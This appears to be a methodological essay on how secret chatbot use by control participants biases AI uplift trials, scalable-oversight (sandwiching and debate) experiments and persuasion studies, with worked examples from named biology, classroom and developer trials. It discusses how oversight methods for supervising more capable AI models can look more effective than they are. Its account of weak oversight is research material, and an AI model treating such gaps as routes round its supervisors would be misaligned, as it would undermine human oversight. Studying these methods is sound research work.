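If the control arm has another form of help, such as a human expert, treatment participants who stop using the AI may have neither, and may do worse than the control arm. The formula at the start assumes that they do as well as the control arm. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes the medical equivalent, in which patients stop taking the new drug and take nothing or something worse. Most of the non-adherence patterns it examines move the estimate towards zero, but this one makes the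 new treatment look worse than it is.

### Why a null result is more dangerous in a safety study

In a productivity trial, attenuation makes positive results more credible, because if AI users still come out ahead when some of the control group has cheated, the real advantage is probably larger. In a misuse study, researchers often hope to show that the uplift is small, and contamination biases the result in that direction. The study then gives only a lower bound on the danger, which is little help in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

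Medical researchers know this problem well. In *Beyond the intention to treat in comparative effectiveness research*, Hernán and Hernández-Díaz (2011) warn that intention-to-treat analyses of placebo-controlled trials underestimate the treatment's effect, so they are not conservative in safety trials. Nor are they conservative in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is no worse than the standard one by more than an agreed margin. In these trials, anything that makes the arms more alike helps the new treatment pass. According to Mo and colleagues, if 10% of participants switch to the other arm's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%.

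Mo and colleagues describe an arthritis trial in which 121 patients were supposed to reduce their medication when their disease allowed it, and 59 were supposed to continue as before. But 37% of the first group stayed on continuous treatment, and 15% of the second had their dose reduced. Since 63% of one arm and 15% of the other got a reduced dose, the intention-to-treat difference would be less than half the true effect, if that effect were the same for everyone. The trial's investigators concluded that dose reduction was no worse than continuous treatment, within a margin of 20 percentage points. Mo and colleagues do not show that this was wrong, but they argue that the switching made the conclusion easier to reach.

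The same calculation applies to a chatbot. Suppose a company considers an uplift of 20 points unacceptable and will release a model only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is below 20. If the true uplift is exactly 20 points, the model would wrongly pass about 2.5% of the time without contamination. With 30% of the control arm cheating, it would pass about 12% of the time with 59 people per arm and about 63% of the time with 500. The model passes more often in the larger trial because the confidence interval narrows around 14 points instead of the true 20. Recruiting more people is a sensible way to restore lost power in a productivity trial, but here it makes false reassurance more likely.

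Careful readers of a null result usually check the upper end of the confidence interval to see how large an effect the study could have missed. Contamination lowers that upper end too. If the trial with 59 people per arm produced exactly the expected results, its interval would run from about 6 to 34 points without contamination and from about −1 to 29 points with it. The second interval includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant uplift. Its upper end is a limit on the difference between the two arms as they actually behaved, though a reader might take it to mean that using AI adds at most 29 points. If everyone gains equally from AI, the corresponding limit on the effect of using it is 29 / 0.7, or about 41 points, although this correction also depends on other assumptions.

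Wang, Berlin and colleagues (2015), in *Causal inference methods to assess safety upper bounds in randomized trials*, studied this problem in diabetes drugs. At the time, American regulators required makers of these drugs to show that the upper limit of the risk ratio for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was below 1.3. Wang and colleagues point out that if a trial finds an increase in risk of no more than 20%, but 40% of patients did not take their assigned treatment, the increase could well exceed 30% among patients who took the drug. Two large trials had recently met the 1.3 limit with intention-to-treat analyses, although about 20% of patients had stopped treatment early.

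Wang and colleagues also simulated trials with 10,000 patients each. When the drug was harmful or beneficial, the intention-to-treat analysis underestimated the effect. When the drug had no effect, the analysis was unbiased because there was no effect to dilute. The same holds for uplift studies. A null result from a contaminated trial may therefore be correct, but contamination also makes a null result more likely when the AI is dangerous. This is one reason to follow McCaslin and colleagues' recommendation that reports of uplift experiments make clear what the experiments have enough power to detect. A power calculation that assumes full compliance will overestimate a contaminated trial's power.

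### Is a contaminated control group the realistic one?

One could object that secret chatbot use isn't really an error. People already have chatbots, including those who might want to build a weapon, so a control group in which nobody uses one doesn't reflect current conditions. If some control participants use ChatGPT, the study may give a better idea of what a new model would add in practice. On this view, strictly enforcing the ban would overstate the uplift.

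The objection is right about which comparison matters for many release decisions. If similar models are already public, a company about to release another one should want to know how much more people can do with it than with the existing ones. Paskov and colleagues report that the right control condition depends on the research question, and that experts wanted researchers to state which existing technology or way of working the AI would replace.

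Even when some participants cheat, a no-AI control group uses chatbots less than the same people would outside the study. In the example, 70% of the control arm works without AI because the researchers asked it to, and many of these people would otherwise have used a chatbot. Suppose that 80% of people use one when they are free to choose, and that the model under test is no better than what they already have. A control group with free choice would then reach 26%, and giving everyone the model would add only 4 points. Compared with no AI at all, the model adds 20 points. The contaminated trial measures a difference of 14 points, which matches neither figure, and a reader can't work out either one from it without knowing how many control participants cheated.

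The share of control participants who secretly use chatbots also varies between studies. If it rose from 10% to 50% between two otherwise identical trials, the measured difference would fall from 18 to 10 points. A reader comparing the trials might conclude that the second model was safer, or that people had become less dependent on AI, when only compliance had changed. Researchers who want a realistic comparison would do better to let control participants use existing chatbots openly and record what they use.

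Even then, a realistic control group can hide growth in AI's total contribution. A similar problem occurs in medicine, where a treatment that is slightly worse than the standard one may pass a non-inferiority trial and become the standard for the next trial. Mo and colleagues explain that a series of such trials can make care steadily worse, a process known as "biocreep", and that non-adherence makes this more likely. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts described a "boiling frog" problem with AI. If researchers compare each new model only with the tools that people already have, they may find a small uplift in every study while the total contribution of AI keeps growing. They could detect that growth by using a control group with no AI, but only if the control participants comply.

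## What happened in uplift trials that banned AI for one group?

In the trials that asked control participants about AI use, few admitted to breaking the ban. Four of 76 beginners in a tightly controlled biology laboratory said they had used AI, as did about 2% of control students in a supervised classroom. Other researchers relied on logs or screen recordings, which can miss chatbot use on a private phone. Secret use is unlikely to explain any of the main results, including the lack of a significant effect in the laboratory trial. In recent research on programmers, many developers have instead openly refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks for which they most want it.

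### A laboratory with locked-down laptops

The strictest ban was in a trial of laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked independently on five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

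Everyone worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. For the control arm, they blocked every AI tool they knew of on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging apps and let participants read online forums but not post, so that nobody could ask an outsider for help. The two arms worked in separate spaces, and monitoring software recorded which programs and websites people used.

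Outside the sessions, the researchers relied on rules alone, telling participants not to study the tasks at home and the control arm not to get help from LLMs. A control participant who got stuck in the morning could still ask ChatGPT in the evening and come back with the answer.

When control-arm participants finished or left the study, Hong and colleagues asked whether they had used an AI tool during it. Sixty-five said never, two said once, and two said occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Nobody said often, and seven people didn't answer. The researchers repeated their analysis without the four people who admitted using AI and reached the same conclusions.

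The four control participants who admitted using AI made up about 5% of the 76 in that arm, but others may have kept quiet. Only 11 of the 31 Prolific workers who left strong traces of ChatGPT in 2023 admitted using it. If the laboratory participants were equally reluctant, about 11 of them, or 15% of the control arm, would have used AI. The total would also be 11 if all seven people who gave no answer had used it. Both assumptions are pessimistic, since the crowdworkers had worked unsupervised on their own computers. However, the temptation to use AI may have grown during the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, control participants became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while the people who had LLMs became less convinced.

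### Could so few violations hide a real effect?

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the treatment arm and 18.8% of the control arm would finish. The treatment arm reached about an eighth of its expected rate. Secret chatbot use in the control arm can't explain that shortfall, because it could raise only the control arm's result and would not lower the treatment arm's. The tasks were much harder for beginners than the researchers had expected.

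Suppose, as an extreme case, that all five control participants who finished did so only because they secretly used a chatbot. Without cheating, four out of 77 people would have finished in the treatment arm and none out of 76 in the control arm. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. It would give a p-value of about 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because so few people in the treatment arm finished, cheating in the control arm could not have hidden a significant result.

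The chatbots may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in the control arm's favour to 6.9 points in the treatment arm's favour. With or without contamination, the trial was too small for such a rare outcome, and the researchers estimate that it had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

Secret chatbot use could have mattered more for one of the easier tasks, keeping cells alive and growing. About 69% of the treatment arm (53 people) succeeded, compared with 55% of the control arm (42 people). The p-value was 0.059, just short of significance. If one control participant succeeded only because of a secret chatbot, the p-value without that success would have been about 0.04, which is significant. But the difference would have grown only from 13.6 to 14.9 percentage points, which is a good reason to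 focus on its size rather than its significance.

The researchers did find a significant difference on this task among the 128 participants who met their attendance criteria (the "per-protocol set"). But this set could still include control participants who had used AI.

The upper end of the estimate matters more here than the p-value. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to LLMs multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an upper limit of about 2.6. Correcting for the four control participants who admitted using LLMs would raise that limit to about 2.7 if they got a quarter of the full benefit, which fits their reports of occasional use. The limit would be 2.9 if they got the full benefit, and 3.6 if 11 people did. Contamination at these levels makes the result somewhat less reassuring but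 doesn't overturn it. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

### A supervised classroom

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, relied on supervisors instead of blocking software to enforce the AI ban. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. They then took a short test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay. Students allowed to use AI during the learning phase found a ChatGPT account already open on their computers. The instructions for the other students prohibited ChatGPT, Claude and other AI assistants.

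Each arm had its own room, with two supervisors who watched the students and marked any rule-breaking on a seating chart. The students had to put their phones away. The survey software saved their writing at intervals so the researchers could spot large blocks of text that appeared suddenly. The students had some reason to cheat, because correct answers and good essays earned tickets for a prize draw.

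In Contractor and Reyes's trial, about 68% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. In the control group, 1% used it according to ChatGPT account activity, and 2% according to their own reports. Students who didn't use the AI they were offered therefore diluted the comparison far more than the few who broke the ban. The AI-allowed group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that ChatGPT raised scores by 10.0 points among students who used it because they were allowed to.

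The control group's essays raise some doubt about these low rates. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classified an average of 12.8% of their text as AI-generated. Contractor and Reyes suggest the figure reflects a combination of secret use, false alarms and students whose own style resembles a chatbot's. In the second session, when nobody had AI or any other outside resource, Pangram flagged only 4.0% of the same group's text. If 4.0% is the normal false-alarm rate for these writers, the other 8.8 percentage points must have another cause.

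The correction formula for imperfect classifiers gives a rough upper figure. Among students who were allowed to use AI and let it do the work for them, Pangram flagged 53.6% of the text. If secret users in the control group worked the same way, they made up (12.8 − 4.0) / (53.6 − 4.0), or about 18%, of the group. That would be 18 or 19 of the 104 control students, and two supervisors in each room are unlikely to have missed so many. The detector's result could have other explanations. In the first session, students could borrow wording from websites and the reading material. Their computers also opened with a Google tab, and Google may have shown them AI summaries. The true share is probably closer to 2% than to 18%, but the detector's result makes it hard to rule out some undetected use.

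Students more often broke a different rule, which banned everyone, including those who had used AI to learn, from using AI or other resources during the tests. On the first test, the rate of rule-breaking was 4.9% in the control group and 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI-allowed group. This raises the AI-allowed group's scores and so inflates the measured benefit of AI. Contractor and Reyes calculate that it could account for about 2.2 of the 6.7 points. Secret AI use in a control group would shrink the measured benefit, but secret use elsewhere in a trial can inflate it, even when the control group uses almost no AI.

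### Logs of the study's own chatbot

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had less control over what participants did on their computers. They gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without chatbots. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on coding problems, usually one each, either with or without chatbots.

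The rules barred the control group from using any LLM. To avoid Google's AI summaries, participants had to switch to the "Web" tab when they searched, so this part of the ban depended on their cooperation. The study's own platform recorded every use of the chatbots it hosted. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out that participants used chatbots elsewhere. But they argued that participants had little to gain from doing so, because most of those who did the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers.

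This argument is somewhat persuasive, but weaker than direct evidence. It applies to most of the written-task participants, but not to the 47 programmers. An hourly wage removes the financial reward for a better answer, but someone who has spent hours on a virology question may still want help out of boredom or pride. The ten people who alternated between conditions also knew from experience what the chatbots could do.

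The researchers relied on the same reasoning when a few participants found some questions from two public question sets in full online. They stopped collecting data early for one set. They thought the problem was minimal for the other, so they asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

Despite these doubts, the main finding is hard to dismiss. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Any secret use by the control group would probably mean the true gain was even larger.

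The size of the gain also limits how common secret use could have been. On the question set with the largest gain, participants with LLMs scored about four times as high as the control group. If a quarter of the control group's answers had come from chatbots and been as good as the treatment group's, they would have produced the control group's entire score, and the remaining answers would have had to earn nothing. Secret use on these questions must therefore have been below 25%, unless the secret users got much less out of their chatbots than the treatment group did. A rate of 9%, as in the Prolific surveys, is still possible and would mean that the true gain was nearly sixfold.

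Logs of a study's own chatbot can also understate contamination in the control group. In *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions*, Mata, Meyer and Page (2026) tested a chatbot that texted reminders, encouragement and quizzes to chemistry students at Georgia State University. They planned to give access to any control student who asked. None of the 170 control students in the pilot did, although many shared laboratory classes with students who had the chatbot. The researchers also found no cases in three more lecture groups the next semester.

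About 10% of the control students who answered a survey had received the chatbot's messages or related information from classmates. The count of zero covers only the university's own chatbot, so it would not include a control student who asked ChatGPT for help with chemistry.

### Screen recordings of programmers

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, could check compliance more directly because its participants recorded their screens. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, so every developer worked under both conditions. When AI was forbidden, developers could not use generative AI tools but could use search engines. To confirm that the developers had complied, human reviewers labelled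 recordings covering most of the tasks.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Secret AI use doesn't easily explain this, since it would normally have made the measured slowdown smaller.

The exception would be developers who broke the ban only on tasks where AI saved them time. The developers did have a motive to use AI. Contractor and Reyes recount that they expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. But reviewers could have seen an AI assistant on the recorded screen, and a chatbot on a phone is of limited use to a programmer, who would have to move large amounts of code into and out of it.

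The four trials differ greatly in how their researchers enforced the ban and in what they know about violations:

| Trial | Enforcement of the ban | Evidence on AI use where it was forbidden | Measured effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Blocked devices and network, monitoring software | 4 of 76 admitted use, 7 gave no answer | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
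| Contractor and Reyes | Two supervisors per room, phones put away | 1 to 2% by account activity and self-report, but a detector flagged 12.8% of text | Test scores 6.7 points higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rules, and logs of the study's own platform | None on chatbots outside the platform | 4.16 times as accurate |
| METR's 2025 trial | Rules and screen recordings | Reviewers checked recordings of most tasks | Tasks took 19% longer |

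The tasks explain the results of the two biology trials better than secret chatbot use does. If secret use had determined the results, the trial with weaker enforcement should have found the smaller effect. Instead, the trial with little control over outside chatbots found a very large gain, while the one with blocked devices found no significant difference in its main outcome. Chatbots are good at answering written questions, but the laboratory participants had to handle cells and equipment, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

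### When participants refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and found it harder to recruit developers because more of them said they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Participants had to submit each task before they learned whether they could use AI for it. In surveys, 30 to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

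METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the lower pay probably contributed to the refusals, but that the main reason was the developers' higher expectations of AI.

Refusal differs from contamination because nobody deceives the researchers. Developers who hold back a task can still obey the rule on every task they submit, and the comparison remains fair for those tasks. But the missing tasks and developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so refusal, like secret use, makes the measured benefit too small.

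Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour and the other seven to 3.6 hours, which saves about 30% of the total time. If the developer holds back the three tasks that benefit most, the experiment measures a saving of only 10%. If the developer instead submits all ten but secretly uses AI on those three when it is forbidden, the average time is 2.8 hours with permission to use AI and 3.1 hours without, a saving of about 9%. Both behaviours distort the result almost equally in this example, but screen recordings could reveal only the secret use, because a developer who held tasks back would still follow the rules on every task submitted.

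Some developers submitted tasks but did not finish them when they could not use AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Abandoning tasks after assignment does more damage than never submitting them, because it upsets the balance between the two conditions created by random assignment. If developers mostly abandon long, tedious tasks, the remaining no-AI tasks are the quicker ones, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

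The estimates from the second experiment are correspondingly uncertain. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much. It also doubts some of the recorded times, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked on their task.

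METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true benefit. This depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first study gives some reason for doubt, because its developers expected AI to make them faster and it made them slower. However, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the newer data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that developers' expectations were at least partly right. AI sped up work by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to speed up a lot, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The tasks that developers held back may therefore have benefited more than the ones they submitted.

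Refusal is less of a problem when participants don't know in advance that they may have to give up AI. Contractor and Reyes recruited students for "a study on learning" without mentioning AI. About 82% of the students who signed up attended the first session, with almost no difference between the arms. But students can do without AI for an hour more easily than professional developers can do without it for weeks of their own work.

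METR is considering several changes to its design. One is to give developers fixed tasks, so they cannot hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. Another is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so each person uses AI for every task or for none. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias among developers, because some would have to give up AI for the entire study.

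## How does it affect oversight and persuasion experiments?

Secret chatbot use can bias an oversight experiment in either direction. It makes a useful oversight method look useless if it happens in the group that works alone, and can make a useless method look useful if it happens in the group that tries the method. In a persuasion experiment, it makes the human persuaders more like the AI they are compared with, which shrinks the measured gap between them. None of the three oversight studies discussed below offers evidence that secret chatbot use produced its main result, but it is unclear what help the unassisted participants in the newest one had.

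### How sandwiching works

It is hard to test whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, because someone has to know the right answers to mark the results. A design called sandwiching uses a model that is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants use an oversight method, such as questioning the model or reading a debate, to try to get reliable answers from it. The experts join only at the end, to check how well the participants did.

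In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified form of this design, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. In her example, which they borrow, people without medical training would try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. They couldn't ask a clinician or read the medical literature, and experts would then judge the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' own experiment used questions with known answers instead of expert judges.

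The design depends on banning expert help, including written materials, because the participants represent people who may one day have to supervise a system more expert than anyone they could ask. If a participant secretly consults a second chatbot that is strong in the subject, they are no longer working as a non-expert.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose participants have to judge whether answers to hard physics questions are correct. They are right 55% of the time on their own and 70% of the time after reading a debate between two AI models, so the debate adds 15 percentage points. Anyone who secretly consults a good public chatbot is right 80% of the time, with or without the debate. The researchers would then measure the following:

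| Secret use in unassisted group | Secret use in debate group | Unassisted accuracy | Accuracy with debate | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| 30% | 0% | 62.5% | 70% | 7.5 points |
| 60% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 0% | 30% | 55% | 73% | 18 points |
| 30% | 30% | 62.5% | 73% | 10.5 points |

When 30% of the unassisted group secretly uses a chatbot, the measured benefit of the debate falls by half. The same rate of secret use removes only 30% of the benefit in the basic uplift example. The loss is larger here because the chatbot helps people more than the debate does.

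Secret chatbot use in the debate group exaggerates the benefit of debate and can make a useless debate look helpful. If 30% of the people reading a useless debate used a chatbot, the group's accuracy would rise from 55% to 62.5%, and the researchers would credit the debate with the 7.5-point gain. Equal rates of chatbot use in both groups would avoid this, but researchers can't assume the rates are equal. People who have to read two long arguments may be tempted to paste them into a chatbot, while people who work alone may feel more in need of help.

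The effect also depends on which chatbot the participant uses. A participant in the unassisted group might ask the same model that wrote the answer under review, and the model may well repeat its mistake. The participant could then accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have doubted. This would lower the unassisted baseline and make the oversight method look better than it is.

Errors that make a method look better than it is are more dangerous. A company might rely on the method to supervise its most capable model, even though the method worked in the experiment only because participants could consult another chatbot. If that model is more capable than every other system, its supervisors will have no equally knowledgeable chatbot to consult.

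### Dropped participants in 2022

Bowman and colleagues published their experiment in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered multiple-choice exam questions on school, university and professional subjects from a collection called MMLU. The other five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words from a collection called QuALITY, and had five minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model from Anthropic and then another 100 alone, without web search or any other outside resource.

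The model's help raised accuracy from 57.2% to 75.4% on the exam questions and from 48.6% to 76.8% on the stories. People who had the model also did better than the model alone, which scored at most 65.6% on the exam questions and 66.9% on the stories.

These figures leave out one of the five participants on each task. Working alone, the person left out of the exam task got 84% of the questions right, compared with an average of 57% for the other four. The person left out of the story task got 89%, compared with an average of 49%. Both beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues dropped them because sandwiching needs participants who lack some knowledge or skill that the model has. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Chance is not a plausible explanation,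 because it would usually move a score on 100 questions by at most 10 points.

The two excluded participants' scores with the model are not reported with the main results, but arithmetic limits how much their exclusion could have changed those results. With all five people included, unassisted accuracy would have been about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories. If the model had not helped the excluded participants at all, the average gain would have fallen from 18.2 to 14.6 points on the exam questions and from 28.2 to 22.6 points on the stories. For the gain on the exam questions to disappear, the excluded participant would have had to score about 11% with the model's help, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. On the stories, some gain would have remained even if the excluded participant had scored zero.

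Excluding the two people enlarged the measured benefit but didn't create it. If they did so well because they cheated, dropping them corrected the unassisted baseline. If they were simply talented, the remaining figures apply only to people who know less than the model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect and say it makes it harder to observe cases in which the model doesn't help.

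The same rule would give less protection today. It removes people who score far above the rest, so it would miss someone whose secret chatbot use raised their score from 57% to 66%. It would also miss cheaters if they made up most of the group, because honest participants would then be the outliers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. If so, the participants beat the model partly because they had knowledge it lacked, and they may not have been especially good at catching its mistakes. A secret second chatbot would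 also supply knowledge that the supervised model lacks, and researchers could mistake the result for skilful oversight.

### Online research with a ban on chatbots

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific questioned GPT-3.5. The rules forbade Google and other outside services. Before the conversation, participants gave their own answers, and 55% were correct. Guessing would have gotten about 50%, so there was limited room for secret chatbot use at that stage. If a secret chatbot had been right 75% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was on these questions, and all the other answers were guesses, about 20% of the answers could have come from the chatbot. After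 the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone.

Each participant received one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly in advance, and in 72 cases the participant still got it right. The researchers examined these conversations and the participants' notes to find out how. In one case, the participant had broken the rules by asking an outside source. The source may not have been a chatbot, but without this check the answer would have counted as a success for questioning the model. Outside help can therefore make an oversight method look more effective than it is. One case in 72 is too few to affect the result, though other participants may have left such help out of their notes.

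The second experiment allowed online research but banned generative AI. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers from the United Kingdom answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer written by GPT-4, which was correct 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes searching the web to check it. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The instructions banned ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat by name and required participants to record their screens.

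The list of questions gave no overall advantage, since participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Secret chatbot use is a poor explanation for this, because both groups had already read GPT-4's answer and another chatbot of similar quality would have told them little new. Recchia and colleagues offer other reasons: the lists may have distracted people from their own line of inquiry, the subjects were difficult, and experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help.

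The incentives changed partway through. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 per question whether or not they answered correctly. The remaining 39 also received $15 for every correct answer, which came to about $500 for someone who got three quarters of them right. They could also stop early if they thought more searching would not help. A bonus for accuracy encourages careful research, but it also makes using a forbidden chatbot more tempting.

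In the first wave, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). In the second wave, the difference was no longer significant (75% against 74%). Recchia and colleagues think that the new incentives may have led both groups to research more thoroughly, or that the second wave was too small to show the difference. The group without the list stayed at 74% accuracy, so there is no sign that the bonus led to much useful outside help. But this is weak evidence, because someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right 75% of the time would have scored about the same.

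### Ten people without the AI's answer

Secret use would matter more in a group of ten people that Recchia and colleagues added but had not announced in their original plan. This group answered the same questions using only web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the other participants, which suggests that the AI's answer added nothing to 20 minutes of ordinary research. If some of the ten had secretly asked a chatbot, they would have had much the same help as the other participants, and the comparison would have hidden the value of that help.

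The individual scores don't fit this explanation well. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Someone who copied answers as accurate as GPT-4's would have got about 36, so the top two either researched very well or used something much more accurate. Another two got only 24 and 28 right, so if they used a chatbot, it didn't help them.

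The researchers chose these four people's work for closer study and trained a model on the best performers' research, so they had good reason to look carefully at what those people did. They would probably have noticed a chatbot on a recorded screen, though not one on a phone. In describing their method, they don't report how often, if ever, participants broke the ban.

The larger problem is that the group had only ten people, and their scores varied so much that the average for similar people could plausibly lie anywhere from about 64 to 82%. The researchers also recruited the group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. If they had dropped the two best performers, as Bowman and colleagues did with theirs, the average would have fallen to about 69%. That would have changed the conclusion, with GPT-4's answers appearing to help by 4 or 5 points, whether or not either of the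 two had cheated.

### Unassisted raters with unknown help

The most recent of the three studies has a less certain baseline. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and AI make different mistakes, in which case combining their judgments could be more accurate than using either alone. In July and August 2026, 416 people recruited through Prolific judged 3,957 items from eight collections. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether a household robot should follow an instruction. Some people worked unassisted. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, or worked through a task that Google's Gemini had split into smaller parts.

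Shi and colleagues write that "actual internet use is unknown". Of the instructions they inspected, only those for the robot tasks banned outside help. The others did not say whether participants could search the web. A person who used ChatGPT on those other tasks may therefore have broken no rule. That would not count as contamination in the strict sense, but "unassisted" would still be the wrong description.

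The results suggest that many unassisted people looked things up. On FACTS Search, a collection of factual questions, the unassisted raters' majority answer was right 80.4% of the time in the test set, while Qwen 3.5 9B, a small language model, scored 7.9%. People are unlikely to have known so many answers from memory. They may have used an ordinary search engine, read the AI summary above its results or asked a chatbot, but the data don't show which.

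Secret chatbot use in the control group affects the measured value of the AI's help. On the FACTS questions, people who saw candidate answers from a version of Sonnet that could not search the web were 26.3 points less accurate than unassisted people. Sonnet's wrong suggestions may have misled them, or they may have stopped looking for answers elsewhere once they had suggestions. Only the first would be direct harm from the candidate answers. If people stopped looking elsewhere, the study partly compared Sonnet's memory with the internet.

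The 300 FACTS questions determine whether Sonnet's candidates help or hurt accuracy on average. Across all 3,957 items, accuracy was 62.5% for unassisted people and 61.7% for people who saw the candidates, a loss of 0.8 points. Without the FACTS questions, accuracy was about 1.3 points higher with the candidates, though both differences are small.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw its candidates were right only 20.6% of the time. Some of that gap could come from unassisted people who searched the web or used a different chatbot. A similar loss on the robot tasks is harder to attribute to outside help, because the instructions banned it. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy was 89.7% for unassisted people, 81.2% for those who saw Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for those who worked with Gemini. However,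 only 11 people supplied the unassisted judgements, and the researchers can't confirm that anyone in the study was randomly assigned to a condition.

Secret chatbot use would also distort measurements of how well people and AI complement each other. Combining two sources is useful only if one is sometimes right when the other is wrong. If people in the unassisted group copied answers from Sonnet, they could never correct its mistakes, and the study would underestimate what people can contribute. If they copied from another company's chatbot, the study would partly measure how two AI systems differ.

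The data suggest that most of the unassisted raters didn't copy a chatbot's answers, though a minority may have. Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlapped on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The overlap was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 between people and the models. If most people had pasted in a chatbot's answers, their errors should have overlapped with the models' about as much as the two models' errors did with each other.

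An unassisted baseline can also be wrong when no one in it uses AI. Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unassisted answers per FACTS question but only about three from each assisted group. They scored the majority answer, which is usually more accurate in larger groups, so AI assistance wrongly appeared to make answers less accurate. On a set of questions about different cultures, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none from people who worked with Gemini. This made Gemini's help look much better than it was. The researchers found and corrected both errors.

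### When the control group does the persuading

Suppose readers in a persuasion experiment rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after they read an argument. Arguments by people move ratings by an average of 6 points and arguments by AI move them by 9, a 3-point advantage for AI. If a third of the human writers secretly submit chatbot arguments that are just as persuasive as the official AI ones, the "human" average rises to 7 points and the measured advantage falls to 2.

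As in uplift trials, this shrinkage makes a reported AI advantage more credible and a finding that AI has only matched people less credible. If people are actually ahead, their measured lead will be smaller than their real one.

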